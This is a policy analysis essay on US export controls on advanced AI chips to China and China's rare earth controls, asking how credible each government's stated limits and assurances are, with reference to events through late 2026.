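The limits on scope were real in the sense that an engineer in Shanghai could calculate from a chip's specifications whether the United States restricted it. But the Bureau issued the main revisions as "interim final rules", which can take effect before the public has commented, so China had no assurance about what would be on sale the following year. The Bureau explained that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire machines and stockpile parts, which is a sound reason for a government that wants its controls to work.

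American officials limited the purpose of the controls mostly in speeches. In the rules themselves, the main limit on purpose was the exemption for consumer chips. American law also blurs what counts as a security purpose. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to maintain leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. If leadership is part of security, a promise to act only for security reasons does not rule out trying to keep a rival behind. Yellen's promise not to seek a commercial advantage was narrower and more useful, because it ruled out a specific aim.

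Officials seem to have seen the lack of an end date as a strength. Sullivan wanted controls to be "robust, durable, and comprehensive", and the Bureau gave durability as one reason for the 2023 revision. In listing the dates for its 2023 chip rule, the Bureau gave an expiry date for only one amendment and none for the controls.

A less prominent part of the October 2022 package came closest to setting a removal condition that Beijing could meet. American officials visit foreign buyers to check that they are genuine, and in China they depend on the government to arrange the visits. Under the new policy, if a government held up a check for 60 days, the Bureau would put the company on an "Unverified List". After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the much stricter Entity List. The day it issued the policy, the Bureau added 31 names to the Unverified List and removed nine that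 had met its requirements. So American officials could write a condition that depended on Chinese cooperation. They wrote none for the chip thresholds, even though the United States had offered Eastern Europe something similar in 1990.

### Did the technology move, or did the aim?

The rules covered far more in January 2025 than in October 2022. One explanation is that Washington's aim stayed the same while the technology changed. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under the limits, and engineers got better at combining weaker processors. Memory became a bottleneck for AI, and Chinese factories improved. Each change let China obtain something the original rules were supposed to deny it, so the Bureau had to add rules to keep the restrictions as effective as before. The other explanation is that officials first wanted to prevent particular military uses and later wanted a general lead over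 China.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist and partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, is one of the sharpest critics of the controls. He argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the yard came to contain whole supply chains because the government never settled what "advanced" meant. The 2022 rules set the threshold for processors at 16 and 14 nanometres, when leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5. Triolo criticises officials for later restricting chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with their rules. He adds that they never weighed the costs and benefits of the 2022 controls, and that no military is known to have gained a decisive capability from generative AI. He suggests updating the thresholds regularly, and sees a clearer sliding scale as one way to keep American companies in the Chinese market while protecting the most advanced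 technology.

Defenders of the controls do not think the lack of a decisive weapon so far defeats their case. As the editor of Triolo's essay summarises it, advanced computing could shape future military balances, and it is prudent to limit access even at a high cost. A government that waited for proof would act only after its rival had the chips. Defenders can also answer the point about 14 nanometres, because a factory that masters these transistors can use much the same machines to progress to smaller ones. If the controls had covered only the industry's leading edge, China could have bought the machines it needed to reach it. Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official who had credited Gates with the slogan, has said that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance, though Triolo quotes him as evidence that later officials lost sight of this.

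Triolo's complaint about costs partly supports the defenders' case. He cites New York Federal Reserve and CSIS findings that the controls hurt American companies, and argues that the controls also helped Chinese toolmakers become serious competitors. A government seeking commercial advantage would be unlikely to give up such a large market, so the losses support Yellen's claim that competitive advantage was not the aim. They are weaker evidence about whether Washington wanted a lead for its own sake, since a government that did might accept the same losses.

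Triolo also makes two criticisms that conflict. He says that a narrow policy widened after 2022, but also that the policy was broad from the outset, because Sullivan had asked for the largest possible lead and named three huge fields as vital to national security. The documents fit the second criticism better. The main change of aim came in September 2022, before the first rule. Most of what the Bureau added up to December 2024 fits the aim of keeping the largest possible lead in computing while China adapted, though the Diffusion Framework went further. But if the aim was constant and had no upper limit, that would not reassure China, because the same aim would keep leading to new rules.

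If the aim was constant and military, items should leave the list as they lose military value, as Gates proposed in 2010. Few items left between October 2022 and January 2025, mainly through the consumer exemption and a narrower definition of the products that contain advanced chips. At the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the performance of Nvidia's leading chips would have roughly tripled over that period, while the main threshold stayed at 4,800. That rules out the old sliding scale but not a narrow military aim, because a chip that can help design a missile today will still be able to do so when better chips exist. An official analysis linking the 4,800 threshold to particular military tasks would support the defenders' view, and evidence that officials picked it to catch Nvidia's best products would weaken that view.

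The timing of new rules is weak evidence of the government's motive. The October 2023 revision followed Nvidia's chip redesign, which suggests the government was closing a loophole. But it also came weeks after Huawei released a phone with a surprisingly advanced Chinese-made processor, so the government may have been alarmed by a rival's commercial progress.

Licensing records would probably be the best evidence of whether the restriction was limited by purpose in practice. One commenter on the 2022 rule asked the Bureau to include in any licensing data it released the applications that were pending, facing refusal, returned without a decision or approved with strict conditions. If such figures showed that Chinese hospitals and carmakers willing to accept inspections usually got their chips, while companies with military ties did not, the restriction would have been limited in practice,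 whatever the published rules allowed. If officials refused both groups at the same rate, the restriction's defenders would need to show that the inspections could not have worked.

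## What do export controls signal when they are also bargaining chips?

Until 2025, American governments generally kept national security controls out of trade talks with China. President Donald Trump's administration then restricted an Nvidia chip, agreed to lift the restriction in a deal over minerals, and allowed sales of a much faster chip. In November 2026 it turned to the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

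| Date | Step | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence required to sell China the H20 chip | Washington promised the licences in July 2025 |
| May 2025 | Commerce Department stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework | Formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of listed companies | Suspension set to last until November 2026 |
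| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 chip | Took effect on 15 January 2026 |
| May 2026 | Guidance on chips for Chinese companies' foreign units | Restated a requirement from 2023 |
| July 2026 | Three export control bills set to join the Senate's defence bill | Pending in Congress that month |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for exports to five countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |

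Beijing could learn little about American aims from the US decision to drop the Diffusion Framework. The framework mainly affected other countries, and industry and American allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster. After the decision, it remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. Rescinding it also removed the classification created to control exports of AI model weights.

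### From ban to bargain in three months

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export limits. In April 2025, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia (2025) told investors that officials were worried about the chip ending up in a Chinese supercomputer, and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders.

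American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. After the London talks, Washington announced that it would lift some export controls in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that month that this was not a "quid pro quo", and cited the H20 restriction as evidence that the administration was tightening controls. In mid-July, after Nvidia announced that it expected to resume sales, Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in an interview carried by the Malay Mail (2025), "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

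Officials gave other reasons too. Bessent said that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, so refusing to sell the H20 would only hurt Nvidia. If that was the real reason, Washington was acting as a narrow denier would when a rival's factories catch up, and it did not need to ask for minerals in return.

David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called the H20 "heavily deprecated" and said the United States still would not sell China its best chips. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) described the reversal as upending the Biden administration's aim of keeping the largest possible lead. The policy Sacks described resembles the older sliding scale, but he did not say how far behind the best chips China would have to stay, so Beijing could not predict from his statement which chips it could buy the following year.

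Lutnick's reason was the least reassuring. He wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025). A Chinese official who took this literally would see the sales as a way to keep China dependent. Relaxing a control can therefore look like containment if the restricting state says its sales are meant to hold back the rival's own industry.

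Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, argued in a letter that the administration had misled the public either when it imposed the control or when it explained lifting it (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They contrasted Bessent's and Lutnick's remarks with the June testimony of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, who told Congress that the administration based its controls on national security and foreign policy interests.

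A more charitable explanation is that officials may have thought the H20 somewhat dangerous but a shortage of rare earths more dangerous, since American weapons makers need them. They could have traded the smaller interest for the larger one without having lied. Even so, the April statement was a poor guide to what Washington would do, because a control meant to last for "the indefinite future" lasted three months. An exemption that Washington declares permanent may be no more reliable.

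The bargain may also have affected the allies whose cooperation the controls depend on. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said China had tried for over 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines if Washington might trade the controls away.

### A price, an expiry date and a faster chip

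In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The payment does not make the chips less useful in a weapons laboratory. US officials may have thought the chips were fairly harmless and seen a chance to raise money, or they may have been willing to accept some danger in exchange for the money. The Chinese government had no way to tell which.

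The next concession was a one-year suspension of a September 2025 rule that had extended the restrictions on listed companies to businesses in which they owned at least half. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the suspension into effect that November. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* warned that the administration could end it early if trade relations worsened.

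Because only the relief had an expiry date, the restriction would return if the two governments did nothing. This lets the restricting state offer the relief again each year in exchange for concessions.

In January 2026, nine months after restricting the H20, the administration was willing to consider allowing sales to China of the H200, a chip more than six times as powerful. The H20 has a total processing performance of about 2,400, and the H200 about 15,800. Besides the volume cap and the testing, the Bureau of Industry and Security required buyers to screen their remote customers, and exporters to list any such customers from China and seven other places. The bureau expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year.

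The relaxation applied only to chips shipped from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same chip for its data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. The reason may be that chips passing through the United States can be tested and taxed there. Fear of military use is a less likely explanation, because American inspectors would probably find it easier to visit a data centre in Malaysia than one in Shanghai.

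The Bureau also wanted the conditions to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This ceiling depends on American computing capacity and is not directly tied to any weapon. China could have a great deal of computing power, as long as it had no more than the United States. This does limit the restriction, but it is hard to reconcile with a purely military purpose.

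In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' units anywhere in the world, a requirement dating from November 2023. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from someone else.

### The November 2026 rule

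On 16 November 2026, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released the rule on rented computing power. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said it closed loopholes that China had exploited "for years" and that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

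*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau advised in January 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this in 2014. Companies that rented out chips were therefore relying on officials' written advice, whereas Nvidia's 2022 chip redesign exploited a gap that officials had not intended to leave. By restricting rentals, the rule withdrew a stated limit. Morrison Foerster adds that the Bureau now makes "contestable" assertions about the legality of some earlier rentals.

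The first part of the rule is the licence requirement for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Several provisions make it hard to avoid:

- Computing power in linked data centres counts together, so an operator cannot split a large customer between sites.
- The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it has bought its chips.
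- A chip stays under the rule when a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.
- Data centres that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Officials will review the applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial that Chinese companies face when they try to buy the same chips for their foreign data centres.

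The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these countries unusually likely to let chips reach restricted buyers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in restricted countries.

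The Bureau gives military reasons for these controls. It argues that advanced AI could help a rival develop weapons of mass destruction, improve its conventional weapons, carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. It calls the remote-access control "a logical extension of existing controls". There is a good case for that view, because a company can train the same weapons model on rented chips as on chips it owns, so a limit on purchases alone would be weak.

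One sentence in the press release gives some reason to suspect another motive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with ordering and writing the rule ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan's outlet that they had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau had not written. The Treasury's role makes it more plausible that Washington wanted something to trade in Shenzhen or afterwards, because Bessent, who runs the department, had called the H20 control a negotiating chip.

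Domestic politics could also explain the timing. Companies had been expecting such a rule, and Congress was likely to look closely at the administration's record on smuggled chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known critic of the controls, had resigned the week before. If Washington had wanted only leverage, it could have threatened to issue the rule and waited for an offer. Instead, it let the rule take effect on 19 November, although the comment period and 90-day deadline left room to soften it.

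### Beijing's reply and the Shenzhen meeting

China responded the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they ran counter to the "common understandings" between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule went against deals between the two leaders. It asked for talks and promised countermeasures "if the US persists" (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). That condition implies a coercive assurance that China would hold back if Washington did.

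Beijing's anger is weak evidence of what it believes, because its spokespeople had used similar language when the news was good. In July 2025, the day after Nvidia said H20 sales would resume, the foreign ministry complained of "malicious attempts to blockade and keep down China". The charge of a broken understanding is more specific and more serious, but outsiders cannot check it because Guo did not identify the understanding in the remarks that Xinhua reported. Washington broke its word if the leaders had agreed to freeze all new technology restrictions, but not if they had only agreed to suspend certain named rules. When an agreement is this vague, both governments can sincerely believe they have kept it.

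The public results of the 2026 summits do not settle this question. Axios reported that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that, after the November talks in Shenzhen, Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent claimed a firmer agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

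These commitments concern how the two countries use AI and don't limit which chips either may withhold. The dialogue might still help if officials used it to explain new controls before issuing them. For now, Beijing can read the full text of the American rule, but not of most American assurances.

### What a rival learns from a trade

So far, the rival has had to distinguish a narrow denier from a government seeking dominance. The H20 deal suggests a third type, a bargainer, which imposes controls partly to have something to trade. Suppose country B initially thinks the three types are equally likely, then sees country A lift a chip control in return for minerals. The probabilities in the table are invented.

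| A's type | B's belief before the trade | Chance that this type would trade | B's belief after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow denier | 33% | 40% | 25% |
| Dominance-seeker | 33% | 30% | 19% |
| Bargainer | 33% | 90% | 56% |

B learns mainly that A bargains. The odds of narrow denial against permanent denial move only from even to four to three. With these numbers, the trade lowers the probability of permanent denial, but also the probability that A restricted the chip because of a specific military danger.

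A bargainer is better for B than a dominance-seeker in one respect, because a bargainer gains nothing from a control it never lifts. But a bargainer has little reason to keep its controls narrow. It gets the largest concessions by restricting whatever B needs most urgently, which could be aircraft engines or design software as easily as chips for weapons research. B should therefore trust A's promise to restrict only military technology more if A is a narrow denier than if A is a bargainer.

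The reversals of 2025 and 2026 are open to the same doubt. An optimist in Beijing could say that Washington has repeatedly shown it will relax controls when relations improve or when a restriction stops making sense. A pessimist could reply that every stated limit has lasted only until officials wanted something else. Both explanations fit the record, and more reversals would not show which is right. Reversals that followed published criteria would be more informative. For example, Washington could have made Bessent's argument about equivalent chips a rule, promising to approve any chip once independent tests showed that a Chinese company was selling an equally good one in large numbers.

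### Whether a bargain can hold

Trading controls may ease the commitment problem more than the information problem, because it gives the rival a way to punish a broken promise. Suppose A promises not to tighten its chip controls, and in return B supplies it with minerals worth 10 a year. A could gain 25 once by breaking the promise, but B would then cut off the minerals for good, starting the next year. If A values each year's payoff at 80% of the previous year's, it would lose minerals worth 40 (10 × 0.8 / 0.2). Since that is more than 25, A would keep its promise even if it were hostile, and B would not need to know A's aims.

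The promise weakens as A finds other suppliers. Once A has opened enough mines that B's minerals are worth only 5 a year to it, A would gain 25 by breaking the deal and lose only 20 in minerals. B can see A building the mines, so it has a reason to build its own chip industry before they open. Both countries may then use the truce to prepare for its end. This is a version of Powell's problem of shifting power, with mines and chip factories in place of weapons.

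Bargaining also rewards governments for imposing new restrictions. By July 2025, China had only been promised renewed access to a chip it could buy freely in March, and it had eased its mineral controls in the same deal. China had stopped rare earth exports in retaliation for Trump's tariffs, so it too gained a concession by lifting a recent restriction. If each side expects concessions for lifting controls, neither can easily make a credible promise not to impose more.

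Congress could make it harder for the president to use export controls as bargaining chips. In July 2026, three bills were set to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where exported chips are, and the Match Act would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking machines. China's embassy said that the United States should stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies".

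If Congress could block chip sales, a president would find it harder to trade them for minerals, and American claims to be acting for security would be more believable. But Beijing would also have less reason to trust a president's offer of relief, which is another instance of Pauly's assurance dilemma. The Chip Security Act might help with both problems if verification made officials more willing to approve civilian sales, although verifying a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing.

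The November rule may soon provide better evidence of American aims. Bloomberg reported that the US-China tariff truce was due to end in January 2027, a few weeks before data centres with large Chinese customers must have their licences. If Washington drops the rule in exchange for a longer truce, Beijing will have good reason to think it was a bargaining chip. If officials instead approve rentals for civilian work and refuse them to companies with military ties, regardless of how the trade talks go, it will be easier to believe that the aim is narrow denial.

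## How has China read the restrictions, and how are its own controls read?

Chinese leaders were describing American policy as containment well before the November 2026 rule. On 6 March 2023, Xi Jinping told a meeting of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States had practised "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" against China. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023) noted in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* that Xi usually avoided such direct charges in public and spoke of "certain" countries instead.

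### Public charges and private belief

Xi had reasons to say this whether or not he believed it. The audience included businesspeople, and investors were blaming his policies for China's weak economy. Wong and colleagues quote an analyst who summed up his choice as "either take the blame or shift it". According to CCTV's Chinese-language report of the speech (2023), Xi then said that the economy had grown by an average of 5.2% a year over the previous five years, which looks more impressive if a hostile power was hindering it.

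State media left Xi's accusation of containment out of their English version, which suggests that he was mainly addressing Chinese listeners. He had also criticised the United States in internal speeches. Those speeches are some evidence that he believed the accusation, because he had less reason to repeat a public excuse to officials who knew the economy's problems at first hand. They don't prove it, because he also needed those officials to accept the cost of replacing foreign technology.

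Xi was describing the five years since late 2017, so most of what he complained about came before the chip rules of October 2022. Sullivan spoke at Brookings seven weeks after Xi's speech and promised a "small yard", but prominent Chinese commentators rejected the promise. Chatham House's *The struggle for the global order* reports that Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, compared the strategy to "looking at the sky from the bottom of a well", a Chinese idiom for a narrow view of the world. A commentary in China Daily, a state newspaper, said the United States wanted to turn its technological edge into "permanent dominance".

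Yan Xuetong, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, did not go as far as Xi. Meng and Xu-Pan (2023) interviewed him for *A closer look at US 'small yard and high fence' policy*. In their summary, he thought Washington was trying to hold back China's high-tech projects rather than separate the two economies. That is close to Sullivan's call in September 2022 for the largest possible lead in certain technologies.

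Chinese experts' writing for domestic readers is somewhat better evidence than speeches of how China reads the restrictions. Shen Yi and Mo Fei of Fudan University titled their study of American chip policy *From "Prevention" to "Containment"*, in the translation introduced by ChinaTalk's *Chinese Think Tanks on US Chip Policy + NSS*. The title implies that the policy was once milder than containment, which a writer who had always assumed the worst would be unlikely to say. But Chinese scholars know which conclusions are safe to publish, so their agreement with the government is weaker evidence than it would be if they could disagree freely.

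*Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from May 2015, called for "independence and controllability" in integrated circuits and other key areas, according to Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026), who studied China's export controls for a research network funded by the Dutch foreign ministry. A government might want its own chip industry because it expects an embargo, or only because it wants a larger share of a profitable business. The plan is therefore evidence that Beijing thought dependence was risky or expensive, but much weaker evidence of what it thought about American motives. After Washington restricted the telecommunications company ZTE, calls for self-sufficiency grew louder, and state media often wrote of "chokepoints" and a "technology blockade".

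More recent accounts differ on how much Beijing thinks is at stake. Chenghao Sun of Tsinghua University and Chong Wang of Sichuan University, who wrote a chapter of the Dutch-funded study, call the restrictions a calculated effort to constrain China's high-tech sectors. Scobell and He (2026) say Beijing presumes that the United States wants to break up China and end Communist Party rule. They add that Chinese leaders feel secure in the short term but worry about the longer term, so they plan many years ahead. If they are right, a promise to keep selling civilian chips would do little to address what China's leaders fear most.

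### What Chinese citizens tell pollsters

Surveys give firmer numbers, but on China's public rather than its leaders. *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports results from the China Pulse survey of 2,506 adults, conducted between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. The sample came from a survey company's panel, with quotas for age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's national security.

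The survey asked how China should respond if the United States went on restricting chip exports:

| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Restrict rare earth exports | 40% |
| Invest more in China's own chip industry | 35% |
| Get round the restrictions through third countries | 21% |
| Negotiate with the United States | 4% |

Zeller and colleagues emphasise the preference for retaliation and interpret it as a sign of frustration. However, 56% chose one of the two answers that would get China more chips, either by making them or by going through other countries. The timing may also have increased support for restricting rare earths, because most of the survey took place just after China's threat to do so had helped produce a truce. In a separate question, 62% wanted China to retaliate in a trade war even if that hurt its own economy. 57% expected a balanced trade deal, and only 5% expected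 China to make great concessions to reach one.

Opinions also moved when relations improved. A telephone poll of 1,002 adults, reported by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, was under way when the two governments announced their tariff truce on 12 May 2025. The share who called the United States a friend of China rose from 13% before the announcement to 20% after it, and the share who wanted Beijing to pursue mainly friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. The poll's margin of error was about four points for the whole sample, so the rise in support for cooperation is unlikely to be chance, though friendlier news coverage after the truce may have caused part of it.

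Experiments can show more clearly how American restrictions affect opinion. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three online surveys of about 3,000 Chinese people each. They told a randomly chosen group that the United States had been raising its trade barriers, then asked all respondents whether China should raise or lower its own. The table shows the share who wanted higher Chinese barriers.

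| Survey | Not told about US barriers | Told about US barriers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | 52% | 70% |

A one-sentence reminder raised support for barriers by 13 to 18 percentage points. The change between the first two surveys was much larger. In the few months between them, Washington increased tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and put Huawei on the Entity List. Different people answered each survey, but differences in age, education and similar traits did not explain the change.

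In the first two surveys, Steinberg and Tan repeated the experiment with technology, which is closer to the case of chips. People who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms. In the trade experiment, people also became less favourable to trade with other countries, so a wish to punish the United States explained only a small part of the effect. If the same is true of technology, American controls could make Chinese buyers warier of Dutch or Japanese suppliers too.

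In the second survey, learning that the United States had not singled out China did little to reassure people. Some respondents read that the United States had raised barriers against all its main trading partners, and others that it had hit China hardest. The two groups' average support for open trade differed by only 0.14 points on an 11-point scale, which could easily be chance. Reminding people that retaliation would break World Trade Organization rules had a larger effect, raising support for open trade by 0.4 points.

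These experiments measured what people wanted China to do, not whether they thought American aims were limited. The participants were younger and better educated than the average citizen. Larger samples would not fix the other problems with polling in China, where Kafura and colleagues warn of a closed media environment and possible self-censorship. Someone who thinks the American controls are reasonable may well not say so to a stranger, so polls probably overstate agreement with the official position. State propaganda does not seem to explain everything, since Steinberg and Tan found similar effects when newspapers were full of the trade war and when they hardly mentioned it.

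None of these numbers is a reliable guide to what China's leaders believe. Leaders have intelligence reports that the public never sees. They also influence what the public reads, so if the public agrees with them, that may only show that people accepted the official message. Public opinion can still limit what leaders do. In 2018 Beijing justified its retaliatory tariffs by saying that the public supported them. A government that has told its citizens to expect containment would also find it awkward to welcome an American concession as sincere.

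### China's own controls

China, which supplies most of the world's rare earths, also restricts exports. In 2023 it began to require licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In 2024 it stopped nearly all exports of both to the United States. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths. CSIS notes that this slowed shipments to every country.

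The broadest rules came on 9 October 2025 and covered five more rare earths, battery materials and processing technology. Some applied to goods made outside China. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the threshold as 0.1% of a listed item's value. A German company selling a listed component to France for €10,000 would need Beijing's permission if it contained €10 worth of the specified Chinese rare earths. Officials would refuse foreign military users "in principle", along with companies on China's control lists and firms at least half-owned by those companies.

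The two governments agreed to a truce within weeks, and China suspended the October rules for a year. It has since extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate notice, described in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), did the same for the ban on gallium and germanium. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the suspension never covered the licences from April 2025.

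| Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No dual-use goods for the US military (2024) | In force |
| No gallium, germanium or antimony for the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Five more rare earths and foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Beijing's assurances about these rules resemble Washington's about chips. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, said in October 2025 that the controls were lawful, served world peace and non-proliferation, and were "not export bans". It promised to approve every compliant application for civil use. It also accused Washington of a double standard, since the American control list had over 3,000 items and China's about 900. The count is a poor measure of scope because a single entry for an essential metal can affect more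 industries than a hundred entries for specialised weapons parts.

China's promise about civilian buyers limits the purpose of its controls more clearly than anything in the American chip thresholds does. But its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, decides which applications are compliant, and outsiders cannot check how many it refuses. When a reporter asked in December 2025 how many companies had received licences, MOFCOM gave no number and repeated that it had promptly approved all compliant civilian applications. Two weeks later, it said it had approved some general licences, which it had promised in October to consider. MOFCOM also said in October that its controls were not bans, but its 2024 rule still barred American buyers from getting gallium and germanium at the time, in principle even for civilian use.

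Independent scholars also doubt that non-proliferation is the main purpose. Qiao-Franco and colleagues conclude that China built its control system chiefly to deter and coerce other governments, and that concern about the spread of military technology has not played a significant role. They add that restricting raw materials helps Chinese manufacturers sell finished batteries and cars instead. Chinese critics similarly suspect that American chip controls, as security rules, also serve to keep an industrial lead.

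### Why Washington doubted the assurances

The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, argued that the October rule gave China "control over the entire global supply chain". He accepted that Beijing might partly be posturing for the trade talks, but saw a broader bid for control, Axios reported in *Bessent says China "can't be trusted" as trade fight escalates* (2025). Greer also held up the text of the May Geneva agreement. He said the United States had cut tariffs under it in return for access to Chinese rare earths, and that China had taken the tariff cut and then tightened its controls.

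American carmakers told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that shipments of magnets had slowed. When his officials asked why, the Chinese side said it probably had "something to do with the holiday". Bessent concluded that "they can't be trusted". The explanation may have been true, since China has a long national holiday in early October. But a government slowing its shipments on purpose could have said the same, so the answer was little evidence of whether the slowdown was deliberate.

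China's account of the same weeks starts with new American restrictions. The ministry complained that the United States had introduced a string of them within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid, including the rule that extended its controls to companies half-owned by listed firms. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a ministry spokesman presented China's measures partly as a response to that rule. Greer denied that the response was proportional and called it "economic coercion of every country in the world", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bessent and Greer play 'good cop, bad cop' with China trade war* (2025). Qiao-Franco and colleagues instead think China copied even the details of American rules to escalate in a balanced way.

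Later events gave Washington more reason for doubt. In January 2026 China imposed controls on Japan, and its rare earth exports to Japan fell by 78% over the next two months, according to CSIS. Some of the lost sales may have been to military suppliers, and some Japanese companies may have stocked up beforehand. But rare earth magnets also go into electric cars and wind turbines, and such a large fall is hard to explain if China was promptly approving every civilian buyer.

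Relaxing export controls can still look threatening. When China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, a Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility" (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Global Rift described the similar extension on rare earths as "a reminder of who holds the switch". Both descriptions are reasonable, because a two-month suspension lets exports continue but the ban could soon return.

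Each government clearly discounts the other's assurances. It is harder to show that each expects its own to be believed, since officials may give them mainly to calm companies and third countries. But both tend to see their own measures as defensive. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* makes this point about China's drive for self-reliance, which Washington often sees as an attack on American leadership and Beijing often sees as protection. Qiao-Franco and colleagues found that public discussion in China mostly presents its export controls as a necessary response to American pressure and gives little attention to their downsides.

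The mutual doubt can be explained without bias, because each side may be judging the other partly by its own conduct. Chinese officials have used mineral controls for leverage while describing them as non-proliferation measures, so they know that such a description can reveal little about a control's purpose. American officials know the same from the H20 chip, whose sale they restricted for security reasons and then allowed in exchange for minerals.

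### Was Beijing's reading settled before 2022?

A good deal of evidence suggests that China's leaders had made up their minds about American aims before the chip rules. If so, better signals would not have changed their view. Qiao-Franco and colleagues write that by the early 2010s top Party circles firmly believed that "foreign hostile forces" wanted to stop China's rise, and they cite a 2012 article by Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. They think the later American restrictions would have alarmed Chinese leaders but not surprised them. By 2018, China saw both the Obama administration's "pivot to Asia" and Trump's trade war as attempts to slow or block its rise, according to The Diplomat (2018).

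The Chinese government set self-reliance in chips as a goal in 2015, three years before Xi said that rising protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach". American actions may have made the policy more urgent, but they did not create it.

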